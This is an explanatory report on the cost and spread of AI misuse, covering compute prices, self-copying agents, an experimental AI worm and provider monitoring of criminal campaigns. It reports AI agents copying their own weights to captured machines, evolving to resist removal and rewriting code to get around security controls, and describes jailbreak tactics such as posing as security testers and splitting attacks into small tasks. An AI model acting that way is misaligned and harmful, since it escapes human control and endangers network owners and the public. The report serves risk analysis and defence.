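Prices fell while cloud companies had spare chips, but demand has since caught up. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a typical one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as coding agents, video generators and open-weight models became more popular. The composite index hardly moved, probably because companies that rent chips by the hour seldom change their posted prices. Instead of raising prices, they ran out of chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or similar chips, half the companies it asked had none available.

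Rental price figures for late 2026 vary with the method. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a transaction price of $2.74 and a median advertised price of $3.53 for mid-October. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median advertised price of $3.92 for early November, although one company charged $1.79. The latest figure, $2.95 for 28 November, is from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

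### How ability gets cheaper while chips get dearer

The cost of a task is the price of a chip-hour multiplied by the number of chip-hours the task takes. If the number of chip-hours falls fast enough, the task gets cheaper even while the price of each one rises.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of achieving a given score fell by 80 to 90 percent each year. Cheaper hardware and stronger competition explain some of the fall. The researchers estimate that better algorithms alone cut the cost by about two-thirds each year. Their definition of algorithms includes better training data and small models that learn from the output of larger ones.

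Suppose the cost of renting a chip for an hour rises by 40% in a year, while the chip-hours needed for a task fall to a third. The task then costs 47% of what it did before (1.4 ÷ 3).

The rate of improvement is uncertain, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 3.22-fold yearly improvement for open models on science questions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75, but notes that the estimate rests on few models and a short period. At the bottom of that range, a 40% rise in rents would cancel most of the gain, leaving the task only 9% cheaper.

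An older Epoch AI estimate was much higher, at 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task. It compared prices per token. Gundlach and colleagues instead counted the cost of the whole test, because newer models often produce many more tokens before they answer.

Newer models can also need fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell by about two-thirds.

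Someone who keeps using the same downloaded model gets only part of this saving. Better software may run it faster, but most of the gain comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, and people who rely on open weights have to wait until a developer publishes one. Epoch AI cautions that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in practice, and that a model may need some minimum size to carry out long tasks. The cost of reaching a given test score may therefore fall faster than the cost of a successful cyberattack.

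### Running a large model compared with modifying one

Developers often compress a model's weights to half a byte each, so a model with 320 billion weights takes up 160 gigabytes. Two H100s have exactly that much memory, but the model also needs room for the text it is processing, so four chips would be more realistic. The table applies the same calculation to larger models, at $2.95 per chip-hour and 730 hours a month. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around three trillion weights.

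| Number of weights | Memory for weights | Fewest H100s | Realistic number | Cost per hour | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 billion | 160 GB | 2 | 4 | $11.80 | $8,600 |
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 8 | $23.60 | $17,200 |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 19 | 24 | $70.80 | $51,700 |

At Sarı's advertised price of $3.92, each of these costs would be about a third higher.

A small fine-tune is cheap by comparison. The attack on the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models took 34 chip-hours, which would now cost about $100, and Lukosiute's weekend of work with Evo 2 cost $760, including the coding agent. Those models were far smaller than the one with 320 billion weights, but even if fine-tuning that model took eight chips a whole day, it would cost about $570, as much as running it for two days.

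The main expense of a large open model is therefore using it continuously. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, has argued on similar grounds that weights give people limited power unless they also have the hardware and tools to use them. The table supports this for large operations, but price is less of a limit for someone who needs only a single afternoon, since five hours on four chips cost $59. That person may not even need to rent chips, because many companies host open models and charge by the token.

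### Harms that grow with compute and harms that do not

Some kinds of misuse need far more computing power than others. A fraud gang that wants to write to a million people has to generate a million messages, and a hacking group may keep agents searching for weak systems day and night. But someone planning one attack might ask a few dozen questions and never use the model again.

The table gives rough prices based on *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* by Ornn, which sells data on chip prices. In September 2026, Ornn estimated that running gpt-oss-120b on a rented H100 costs between $0.27 and $0.64 per million output tokens, depending on how busy the chip is. The table uses the higher figure. The amounts of text are illustrative, except for 5 million tokens a day, which Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated some Apple engineers could generate with a leading Claude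 model on their daily allowance.

| Use | Output tokens | Cost at $0.64 per million | Cost if compute were ten times dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on one attack | 100,000 | $0.06 | $0.64 |
| One million short scam messages | 300 million | $192 | $1,920 |
| Long conversations with one million people | 20 billion | $12,800 | $128,000 |
| 1,000 hacking agents for a month | 150 billion | $96,000 | $960,000 |

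Dear compute does nothing to stop the person who wants advice, who would still pay less than a dollar.

A tenfold rise in the price of computing power could stop some fraud. Suppose one in 50,000 people who have a long conversation with a gang's scam chatbot loses $2,000. A million conversations would then bring in $40,000 from 20 victims, enough for a good profit at today's prices but a heavy loss at ten times the price. Short scam messages would probably remain worthwhile even then. Hacking agents would too, if the group using them expected a single ransom of $2 million.

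These are low estimates, because gpt-oss-120b is cheap to run and was poor at hacking in OpenAI's tests. A criminal who needed a model ten times as expensive to run would already face the costs in the last column. But rental prices don't affect people who make sexual images on a home computer, or attackers who run their models on stolen computing power.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient computing. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of AI capability as it gets cheaper, and the performance effect is that everyone can reach a higher level on the same budget. The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect, so they tend to discover new capabilities first and stay ahead.

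Suppose an ability costs $30,000 to reach and efficiency triples every year. After four years, the ability costs about $370, so a hobbyist with $1,000 can afford it. By then, a company spending $1 million can do what would have cost $81 million at the start. The company still has a thousand times the hobbyist's budget, and its lead has not shrunk.

That lead protects other people only if defenders use the better models to fix flaws before hobbyists can exploit them. The time between when an ability first appears in a few models and when it becomes widely available is sometimes called an adaptation buffer.

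Pilz, Heim and Brown focused mainly on the cost of training a model. Open weights let hobbyists skip that cost and pay only to run the model, which shortens the buffer. Gundlach and colleagues found that in late 2025 open-weight models offered much of the best value at low and middle prices, while closed models mostly held the top scores. Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models was rising between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because they were larger and did more reasoning.

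### What researchers expected of cheap fine-tuning in 2023

In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) predicted that fine-tuning would become accessible to more people because each fine-tune would need less computing power and less hand-made data, and because groups of people would find ways to share the cost.

They were largely right about the first. They pointed to compressed weights and to small add-on files, the kind that later made up most of the celebrity models on Civitai. By 2023, one method combining the two had cut the memory needed for fine-tuning 15-fold. Coding agents have since reduced the need for expert labour too, as in the Evo 2 experiment.

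Chan and colleagues thought that many people might share the cost of training highly capable models by pooling their computers over the internet, perhaps anonymously, and that nobody would be able to test all of these models for danger. The leading open-weight models of late 2026 instead come from identifiable companies such as Moonshot, Z.AI and Amazon. People mostly share costs more simply, with one person paying for a fine-tune that thousands download.

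Chan and colleagues' most important prediction, that cheaper fine-tuning would on balance help attackers more than the people trying to stop them, is harder to check. Their example was chemical attacks by small groups, though they did not think the models of 2023 were useful for such an attack. Sexual deepfakes fit their argument well, but evidence on other harms is thin. Polls described in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found no detectable increase between June and September 2026 in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But a poll of households could easily miss attacks on companies and cannot rule out a rare disaster.

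### A forecast that compute will become much dearer

In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects chip rents to keep rising for some years. He reasons that people will pay for a chip according to what it can earn. If an H100 could run a model as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year. That is about $28.50 an hour, nearly ten times the price in late November.

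Supply may not grow fast enough to prevent this. Patel calculates that the computing available to AI companies triples each year, because better chips multiply it by 1.4, new factories by 1.2, and production capacity taken from other devices by 1.8. The capacity that can be taken from other devices will soon run short, because AI already uses most of the advanced capacity. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing about 10-fold a year and the capacity to produce them 3.4-fold, though it called its estimates highly uncertain.

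Patel admits that similar forecasts have failed before. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that a basket of metals would become more expensive over ten years, and lost. Patel thinks chips are different because manufacturers can't increase supply as easily. A large increase in the number of AI engineers might also reduce what each one earns, and so reduce the rent for a chip.

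Even a tenfold rise in the price of computing power might not keep a given ability out of reach for long. If algorithms improve 3.22-fold a year, two years of progress would offset the rise. At the low estimate of 1.54-fold a year, offsetting it would take more than five years.

While rents for computing power were high, they would mainly exclude people who earn little from each hour of it. Patel expects makers of trivial AI videos to be priced out, and low-yield scammers might be too. A ransomware gang, however, could afford to outbid many honest businesses. Patel expects compute to become cheap again eventually, once robots can build chips from raw materials.

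### What checks on customers could do

Companies that rent out chips could verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They know how many chips a customer uses and for how long, though they don't usually look at what the customer runs. Reliable records would help police trace the person behind a fraud operation, and might deter people who fear being identified. A company could also ask questions when a new customer with no obvious business wants two dozen chips around the clock.

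The current chip shortage makes identity checks easier to introduce. A company with more customers than chips loses little by turning away someone who refuses to give a name, but when chips are plentiful, it loses a sale.

But a chatbot that defrauds pensioners uses chips in much the same way as one that answers questions about train times, so providers would have to rely mostly on identity checks. Criminals can use stolen identities or front companies, and they can try many providers, since Sarı tracks 75. SemiAnalysis has also heard of customers dividing up their rented chips and subletting them, so even an honest provider may not know who is using its machines.

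Small jobs are the hardest to catch. Checks that applied only to customers who spent more than $10,000 a month would miss a $100 fine-tune, the 320-billion-weight model running continuously on four chips, and anyone who split a larger order between companies. Checking every customer would cover these cases, but it would place some burden on students and small firms and would still miss people who use their own computers.

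## Self-copying agents and a worm that runs on stolen computers

Identity checks don't stop people who steal computing power instead of renting it. Computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from one machine to another without human help, can automate this theft. In 2026 researchers described two ways AI could spread like this. In one, an agent copies a few text files and relies on other companies for everything else. In the other, a worm carries an open-weight model and runs it on the machines it breaks into.

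### Agents that consist of a few text files

OpenClaw, which became popular in late January 2026, is free software that turns a language model into an agent that can work on its own for long periods. The software is the same for everyone, and one agent differs from another only in a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that describe its personality. The model usually runs on a provider's computers.

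The LessWrong author eggsyntax warned in *Personality Self-Replicators* (March 2026) that such agents are much easier to copy than models. A model with 500 billion weights is about a terabyte and would take nine days to upload over a slow home connection, while an agent's text files would take a fraction of a second.

In a harmless case, a user tells an agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent rents a server through the user's account at a hosting company, puts its files there and starts the copy. Eggsyntax worries about unsupervised agents that keep copying themselves or run scams to pay their bills.

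Money is a real obstacle for self-copying agents. Free servers exist, but an agent that keeps running will eventually have to pay for a server and for the model. People have already set agents to earn money from prediction markets, odd jobs and new cryptocurrencies, and many of these attempts failed. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a forum post about agents that pay for themselves, drew the objection that a lone agent would always be at a disadvantage. A company can run the same model more cheaply because it buys computing power in bulk, so it would undercut the agent on honest work, and criminal gangs could do the same on dishonest work.

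### Who could shut such an agent down

Someone first has to notice the agent, which may look like any other small program that sends questions to a language model. After that, eggsyntax sees four main ways to stop it:

- The hosting company can close the server. This works well with an ordinary host, but less well if the agent hides its location or runs on a network that no single company controls.
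- The model provider can refuse to serve the agent, which can then switch to another provider or to an open-weight model.
- Banks and card companies can cut off its money. Cryptocurrency is harder to block.
- Security researchers may find a flaw in the agent software that lets them disable it, although its developers fix such flaws quickly.

Shutting down an agent could be simple or very difficult, depending on the agent. The hardest to shut down would be one that used an open-weight model and a hosting network with no owner.

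Eggsyntax compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses, which includes scams, spam, stolen computing power and the cost of defending against them. These agents seem unlikely to threaten civilisation, and a model that could steal its own weights and operate outside human control would be much more dangerous. But the agents need less ability than such a model, so they may arrive sooner. This estimate of the harm seems reasonable for agents that depend on hosted models, since several companies could each act against them.

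### The worm experiment

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues tested a worm that needs none of those companies. They ran it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, a mix of servers, workstations and smaller devices like those in an office. The researchers had deliberately given every machine at least one weakness. They started the worm on one extra machine inside the network and did not help it after that.

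| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| Took full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Started a working copy | 20.4 | 62% |

The study reports that the worm took control of 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 weaknesses the worm identified. The worm reached about five generations on average and seven in some runs, with each generation copied from the one before.

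Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded. When an attempt failed, it was usually because the model chose the right approach but made a mistake in carrying it out. The worm did well overall because other copies tried again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, four tries per machine would be enough to capture 90% of machines. The worm captured only 70% in a week, which suggests that some machines were much harder to take over than others.

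Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given public information about these flaws, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. This weakens the reassuring argument that an openly released model becomes less useful to hackers as companies fix the flaws it learned about in training. An attacker can keep giving the same model information about new flaws.

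The model was an unnamed open-weight one from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues built software around it that supplied some of the knowledge it lacked, and did not fine-tune it. They criticise earlier safety tests, including OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, for paying too little attention to such software. They have kept their own software private, so an attacker would have to build something similar.

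The worm did not complete the whole cycle in these runs. To save on hardware, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of 30 chips outside the test network, and the worm's copies sent their requests there. The researchers separately tested whether the worm could start its own model on a captured machine with a suitable chip. It succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts, but it was given administrator access from the start. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a test by the non-profit Palisade Research that combined more of these steps. AI agents broke into vulnerable machines, copied their own weights there and launched working copies that could continue the attack.

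### Which shutdown points disappear

| What someone could cut off | OpenClaw-type agent on a hosted model | Worm with an open-weight model on stolen machines |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider can block the agent | Nobody can; the worm has its own copy |
| The computer | The hosting company can close the account | There is no account; each owner has to clean their own machines |
| Money | Banks can freeze it, though cryptocurrency is harder | The worm needs none |
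| The software | A flaw may let defenders disable it | The same |
| Network connections | Internet companies can block them | Owners can disconnect machines or divide up their networks |

The worm runs on stolen computers, so it doesn't go through a model provider, the kind of company best able to stop it. A provider can find agents in its logs and block thousands of them at once. An office manager whose computers are infected can deal only with those computers, and may not know that anything is wrong.

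A worm that steals computing power also doesn't have to earn money to pay for it. The objection that a lone agent can't compete with a company that could run the same model more cheaply therefore doesn't apply.

For this reason, Guan and colleagues put the attacker's marginal cost, the cost of one more infection, at zero. This leaves out the work of building the worm and getting into the first machine. After that, the victims supply the chips and the electricity. Ordinary worms also spread almost for free, but they can use only the weaknesses their makers wrote into them. The new worm adapts to each target at no extra cost to its owner, while a skilled hacker needs hours or days of paid work to do the same.

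Using stolen computers saves only a modest amount of money, though. The 15 runs shared 30 chips, so each used about two for a week. At the late-November rent for an H100, each run would cost roughly $990, or $49 for each machine that ended up with a copy. A ransomware gang could easily pay this. The gang gains more from having no supplier who could ask questions, keep records or end the service.

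The worm's reliance on captured chips is also a weakness. Most machines on a network cannot run the model, so the copies of the worm on them have to send requests to a machine that can. If defenders find and disconnect the few machines with suitable chips, the other copies can do very little until they reach another machine that can run the model.

### From twenty test machines to a disaster

Two computer worms did widespread damage in 2017 without using any AI. WannaCry locked the files on hundreds of thousands of computers within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya, released later that year, was designed to limit its damage to Ukraine but spread around the world. In a GovAI report, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. An accidental off switch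 in WannaCry's code stopped it after seven hours. They think either worm could have done about $100 billion of damage with modest changes.

The experimental worm is far from causing $1 billion of damage. WannaCry cost an average of several thousand dollars per machine. At $5,000 each, the 20 machines taken over in an average test run would come to $100,000. To do $1 billion of damage, a worm would need to take over about 200,000 machines, or 10,000 networks like the one in the experiment. If each network needed two chips for a week, attacking them all in one week would take 20,000 chips. With 2,000 stolen chips, it would take ten weeks, which would give defenders time to respond.

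Chips with enough memory to run the model are common in data centres but rare elsewhere. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data-centre chips in four years, most of them with enough memory. But these chips typically cost at least $25,000 each. Five of the 33 test machines counted as having one, whereas an ordinary office with 33 machines probably has none.

The test network was also unusually easy to attack. Every machine had a known weakness and could reach every other machine, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. On a real network, the worm would have to search many secure machines to find a weak one, and checking each one would take time and might set off an alarm. If one machine in ten were vulnerable, the worm would have to examine 330 machines to find the same 33 targets. The experiment also began with the worm already inside the network,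 so it did not test how many networks a worm could enter from the internet.

The researchers deliberately designed the worm without concealment. It left regular traces that monitoring software could have recognised, so it might have done badly against a company with a good security team. But a criminal would try to hide the worm, and the results do not show how a hidden worm would do against defenders who were looking for it.

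This worm spreads slowly, which helps defenders for now. It took about five days to reach half of a very small network because it sent the model hundreds of queries about each target. By contrast, a worm with fixed instructions can spread as fast as the network allows. Guan and colleagues expect the delay to shrink as chips and models improve.

The 2017 worms were so destructive because both used exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, that worked on very widely used software and did not need anyone to click on anything. The US National Security Agency had developed these exploits in secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked them in April 2017, and both worms used them within two months. Halstead and Righetti consider finding such an exploit the main obstacle to a very damaging worm, often at least ten times harder than the other work involved.

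The experimental worm relied on known flaws and ordinary carelessness, such as default passwords, and found no new flaws. Guan and colleagues reply that most real attacks do the same, and that companies could have installed a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry and NotPetya months before either worm appeared. They are right that a worm can do a lot of harm without a new discovery. But this kind of worm has to find a different weakness on each machine, which takes hundreds of questions per machine. It has no single method that works on hundreds of thousands of machines at once, so it seems more likely to cause many separate losses than a sudden global one.

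A model that could find powerful new exploits would change this. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters, with 17 to 21 people answering each round. They asked what would happen if an AI model with open weights and no safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such an exploit within three months. In this scenario, the typical estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage rose to tens of billions of dollars a year.

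The surveyed experts thought AI would reach that level around 2031, and the forecasters said 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has since become much better at writing exploits. Most respondents thought keeping such a model behind safeguards, or giving defenders a four-month head start before publishing it, would reduce the danger, but they disagreed widely about how much.

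If AI made worms easy to write again, some individuals would probably go back to writing them. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands or even millions of computers. Better security then made this too difficult for most of them, and the major recent attacks came from governments.

### Cheap devices and evidence outside the laboratory

The shortage of suitable chips may not protect ordinary networks for long. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic study published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) argue that small models could be months away from spreading across cheap household devices. Their team ran a Google model with 26 billion weights on 15 connected Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each.

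The model ran at only 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. If taking over one more device took 60,000 tokens, the boxes would need almost two days to do it. An independent copy of the same model would then need another 15 boxes. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to take days to double.

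In a separate test on eight simulated Android devices, a more capable model, GLM-5.2, reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had made these devices easier to break into by removing the password from a developer tool, and they treat the result as an upper bound. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could do many of the steps individually but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Arntz (2026) points out in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns* that no model in the study was both capable enough to spread and small enough to run on the devices it would attack. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the usual rate.

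Much smaller models are still unreliable. Saxton ran a model with a billion weights on the cheap computer that controls his house and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to use. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

There were no known reports of an AI-driven worm spreading outside a laboratory by late 2026, although a slow one on neglected devices might go unnoticed for some time. Networks of hijacked devices are common, but people control them with ordinary software. Arntz gives the example of Mirai, which took over routers and security cameras and used them to flood websites with traffic. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in the summer is a closer case, but it attacked using computing power that OpenAI supplied, so the company could switch it off.

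Several outside experts who spoke to Live Science thought the larger danger was criminals using AI agents to automate hacking methods that already work. Arntz quotes a similar view from Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois. A criminal group that directs its own agents can choose valuable targets and change its plans, and it has little reason to release something it can't control. A commenter on *The Agentic Clusterfuck* nevertheless predicts the first self-copying AI worm in the wild by July 2027.

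### Why early containment could be easier

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it, so somewhat slower detection can turn a small outbreak into a very large one. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 copies, and each copy makes a new one every two days. If defenders remove copies after one day on average, each makes only half a copy, and the outbreak dies out after about 100 more. If they take four days, each copy makes two, and after ten generations there are more than 100,000.

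Waiting also makes the clean-up harder. Guan and colleagues note that copies of their worm could reinfect a machine after its owner had cleaned it. A company with three infected machines can disconnect them all at once, but if the worm has spread to three thousand machines across many companies, some will still be infected while others are being repaired. Those could reinfect the repaired machines unless the owners also fix the weaknesses that let the worm in.

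A further reason, according to Eggsyntax, is that the agents may evolve. An agent can change its own text files, if only by adding notes about what has worked, and its copies inherit the changes. Agents whose changes help them avoid removal or find money will leave more copies, so the population should become better at surviving, within the limits of the models it uses, even if nobody intends it. Defenders might remove the first few agents fairly easily, but once selection is under way, removal could become much harder or even impossible.

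The number of copies matters because a large population is more likely to include one that can escape. For example, defenders might find a method that removes almost every agent, but one in 1,000 might happen to have a change that protects it.

| Copies when defenders act | Chance that at least one is protected |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A protected agent could then multiply, and the same method would not work on its descendants. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics in much the same way. WannaCry could not do this. All its copies contained the same off switch, so discovering that switch was enough to stop the worm even after it had reached a great many machines.

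The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Eggsyntax reasons from how selection works in general and does not test the claim. The worm experiment gives it some support, because agents sometimes rewrote their own code to get around security controls, although nobody had told them to improve themselves. Copies can therefore diverge in ways that might matter. For selection to follow, later copies would also have to inherit the changes and spread more successfully because of them, and the study's main results do not measure either. Seven days and at most seven generations gave selection little time to work. Many changes would also presumably break an agent or make no difference.

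Emotet, a malicious program that eggsyntax mentions, shows that late containment can fail even without evolution. In 2021, police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, but it was spreading again within a year. Emotet had people behind it who could rebuild it, so its return is better evidence of the persistence of criminals than of selection among copies.

Reinfection and sheer numbers are reasons to act early even if selection is weak. Eggsyntax wants hosting companies, model providers and financial services to plan their responses before self-copying agents appear. Network owners would have to prepare for a worm that uses none of these services. Guan and colleagues recommend that owners use AI to find and fix weaknesses, divide their networks so that one infected machine cannot reach all the others, and check every request for access, even from inside. These measures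 would also work against ordinary hackers, so the money would not be wasted if AI worms never left the laboratory.

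## Monitoring: what providers catch and what they cannot see

When a worm runs its own copy of a model, no provider has a record of its requests. The best-documented criminal uses of AI ran on hosted models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the cases they find. These reports are the most detailed evidence on how criminals and spies use AI, but each company sees little beyond its own services.

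### Campaigns that ran on hosted models

The table describes five campaigns that used Anthropic's Claude, all taken from the company's reports. The first two come from *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the third from *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), and the last two from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Campaign | Known duration | Targets and victims | What Anthropic did |
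|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | At least a month | Potentially 17 or more organisations | Banned the accounts, began building a detector, shared technical details |
| Intrusions in Vietnam | 9 months | Telecoms companies, government databases, agricultural systems | Added monitoring, informed authorities |
| Espionage, 2025 | No start date published | About 30 targets, a handful breached | Banned accounts over ten days, told victims and authorities |
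| Political hacking, spring 2026 | 1 month | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Stopped the activity, strengthened its safeguards |
| Fake dating profiles, April 2026 | 2 weeks observed | At least 25,000 people drawn into conversations | Banned the accounts, told other AI companies, Apple and Google |

In the extortion case, one criminal used Claude Code to break into hospitals, emergency services and government bodies, steal their data and threaten to publish it. Claude read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and the demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Anthropic's staff found this campaign and the one in Vietnam through ad hoc searches, which can happen long after a provider has logged the crime. They built automated detection for such activity only after finding the two campaigns.

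The spies, whom Anthropic describes as a Chinese state-sponsored group, told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. A refusal depends mostly on the current request, so these tactics worked for a while. Monitoring can examine thousands of requests together, and the group's sustained activity eventually exposed it.

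The political hacker, a French speaker who attacked European parties, media and think tanks, was harder to spot because the hacker's requests were mixed in with those of real customers. The hacker had stolen those customers' access keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The hacker took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform, and also built a dark-web search engine for looking up people linked to the targeted movement.

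The dating fraud was hard to detect for a different reason: each exchange looked like ordinary role play, and nothing in it showed that the user thought the other person was real. An app studio had Claude play more than 4,700 personas, and users paid to keep chatting with them. Claude wrote about 2.4 million messages in two weeks. Models from other companies suggested replies for the studio's human workers and made the pictures.

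OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports that attackers rarely keep to one platform and may use several AI models in one operation. But providers sometimes learn more than attackers intend. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), people running fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas also asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, which revealed how they tried to stay hidden.

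### What a ban achieves

A group banned from one tool may soon find another. In October 2024, Anthropic's automated systems banned two of four new accounts belonging to North Korean hackers before the hackers had sent any requests, and the hackers abandoned the other two. Their campaign continued without Claude, and outside researchers have since counted more than 140 victims.

In May 2026 Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform hid what its users wrote by going through a service that keeps no record of content, and its developer set it up so that requests Claude would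 refuse went to more permissive models.

Safeguards still reduced the help some people got. Another researcher, who was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but filters on Anthropic's stronger models restricted the work to its weakest ones. Anthropic judges that those weaker models provided mostly clerical help. This protection depends on the researcher being unable to get better help elsewhere, so it will weaken as open-weight models improve.

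### An open model with a record

Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer, but The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* mentions open models in the cloud as a possible exception. In July 2025, for example, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described a program that used Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, to generate commands to run on infected computers. Investigators linked the program to a Russian state hacking group. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI while it runs.

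The program sent its questions to Qwen through Hugging Face's hosting service instead of carrying the model with it, so the host could have logged them and cancelled the access keys, even though the weights were public. Cancelling the keys would have stopped the program from getting new commands until the hackers connected it to another host. But the Ukrainian team learned of the program from the emails that had delivered it to officials, not from the host. The hackers could also have run Qwen on their own server, which would have left evidence only on the victims' computers.

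### Models without refusals

Hugging Face also lets people download models to run elsewhere, but it can't see how they use them after the download. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

Other counts differ. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports more than 6,000 models under one such label in May, up from about 600 in 2024. It attributes the growth to a recent method that edits the weights directly and takes much less time and expertise. But *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) had already examined 8,608 repositories of modified models by September 2025, so a total depends heavily on what the researchers include. Labels miss models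 whose uploaders do not advertise the change, so *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for them by tracing which models and data each model was built from. Many entries are also copies or compressed versions of others, which inflates the totals.

Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals may be able to do all of these even if nobody designed it to. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks. In November, Stokel-Walker found that the site still hosted other unrestricted models from the same uploader, along with models from other people advertised for the same purpose. The company did not explain why it had removed only that one. If a model breaks the rule only because of how it is advertised, its uploader can comply by rewriting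 the description and leaving the weights unchanged.

The developer of one tool for removing refusals told Stokel-Walker that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine", and that people do not necessarily use the result for crime. That is surely true of many users, since novelists, security testers and people who dislike being refused have other reasons to want such a model. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but objects to offering everyone a model with the safeguards already removed. His objection is strongest for people who could not remove them on their own, and nobody knows how many of the downloads are theirs.

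In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works to stop terrorists from using the internet, published a pilot test of how readily models would help a terrorist. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what a web search would find. The models refused outright in 57% of answers, and in another 15% they opened with a refusal or warning but then supplied the material.

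The models complied 17% of the time when the user declared a harmful purpose, but 42% of the time when the user asked for the same thing while claiming to be a researcher. The spies who posed as security testers had relied on the same weakness. A model usually cannot check such a claim, but a provider can at least compare it with the account's other activity.

Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest models in the pilot, so open weights alone did not determine how a model behaved. But two models with their safeguards removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Each test was a single question with no second attempt, so a persistent user would probably get more out of the other models too. The pilot did not measure how often terrorists make such requests.

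### Why known cases are a poor guide

A provider may notice misuse of a hosted model even if no victim does, but misuse of a private copy becomes known only if a victim notices the harm, someone investigates, and the investigation shows which model the offender used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that providers catch 100 of the 200 criminal campaigns on hosted models, and that investigators know of four campaigns that used private copies.

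| Share of private campaigns that investigators trace to a model | Campaigns implied by four known cases |
|---|---|
| 50% | 8 |
| 10% | 40 |
| 2% | 200 |
| 1% | 400 |

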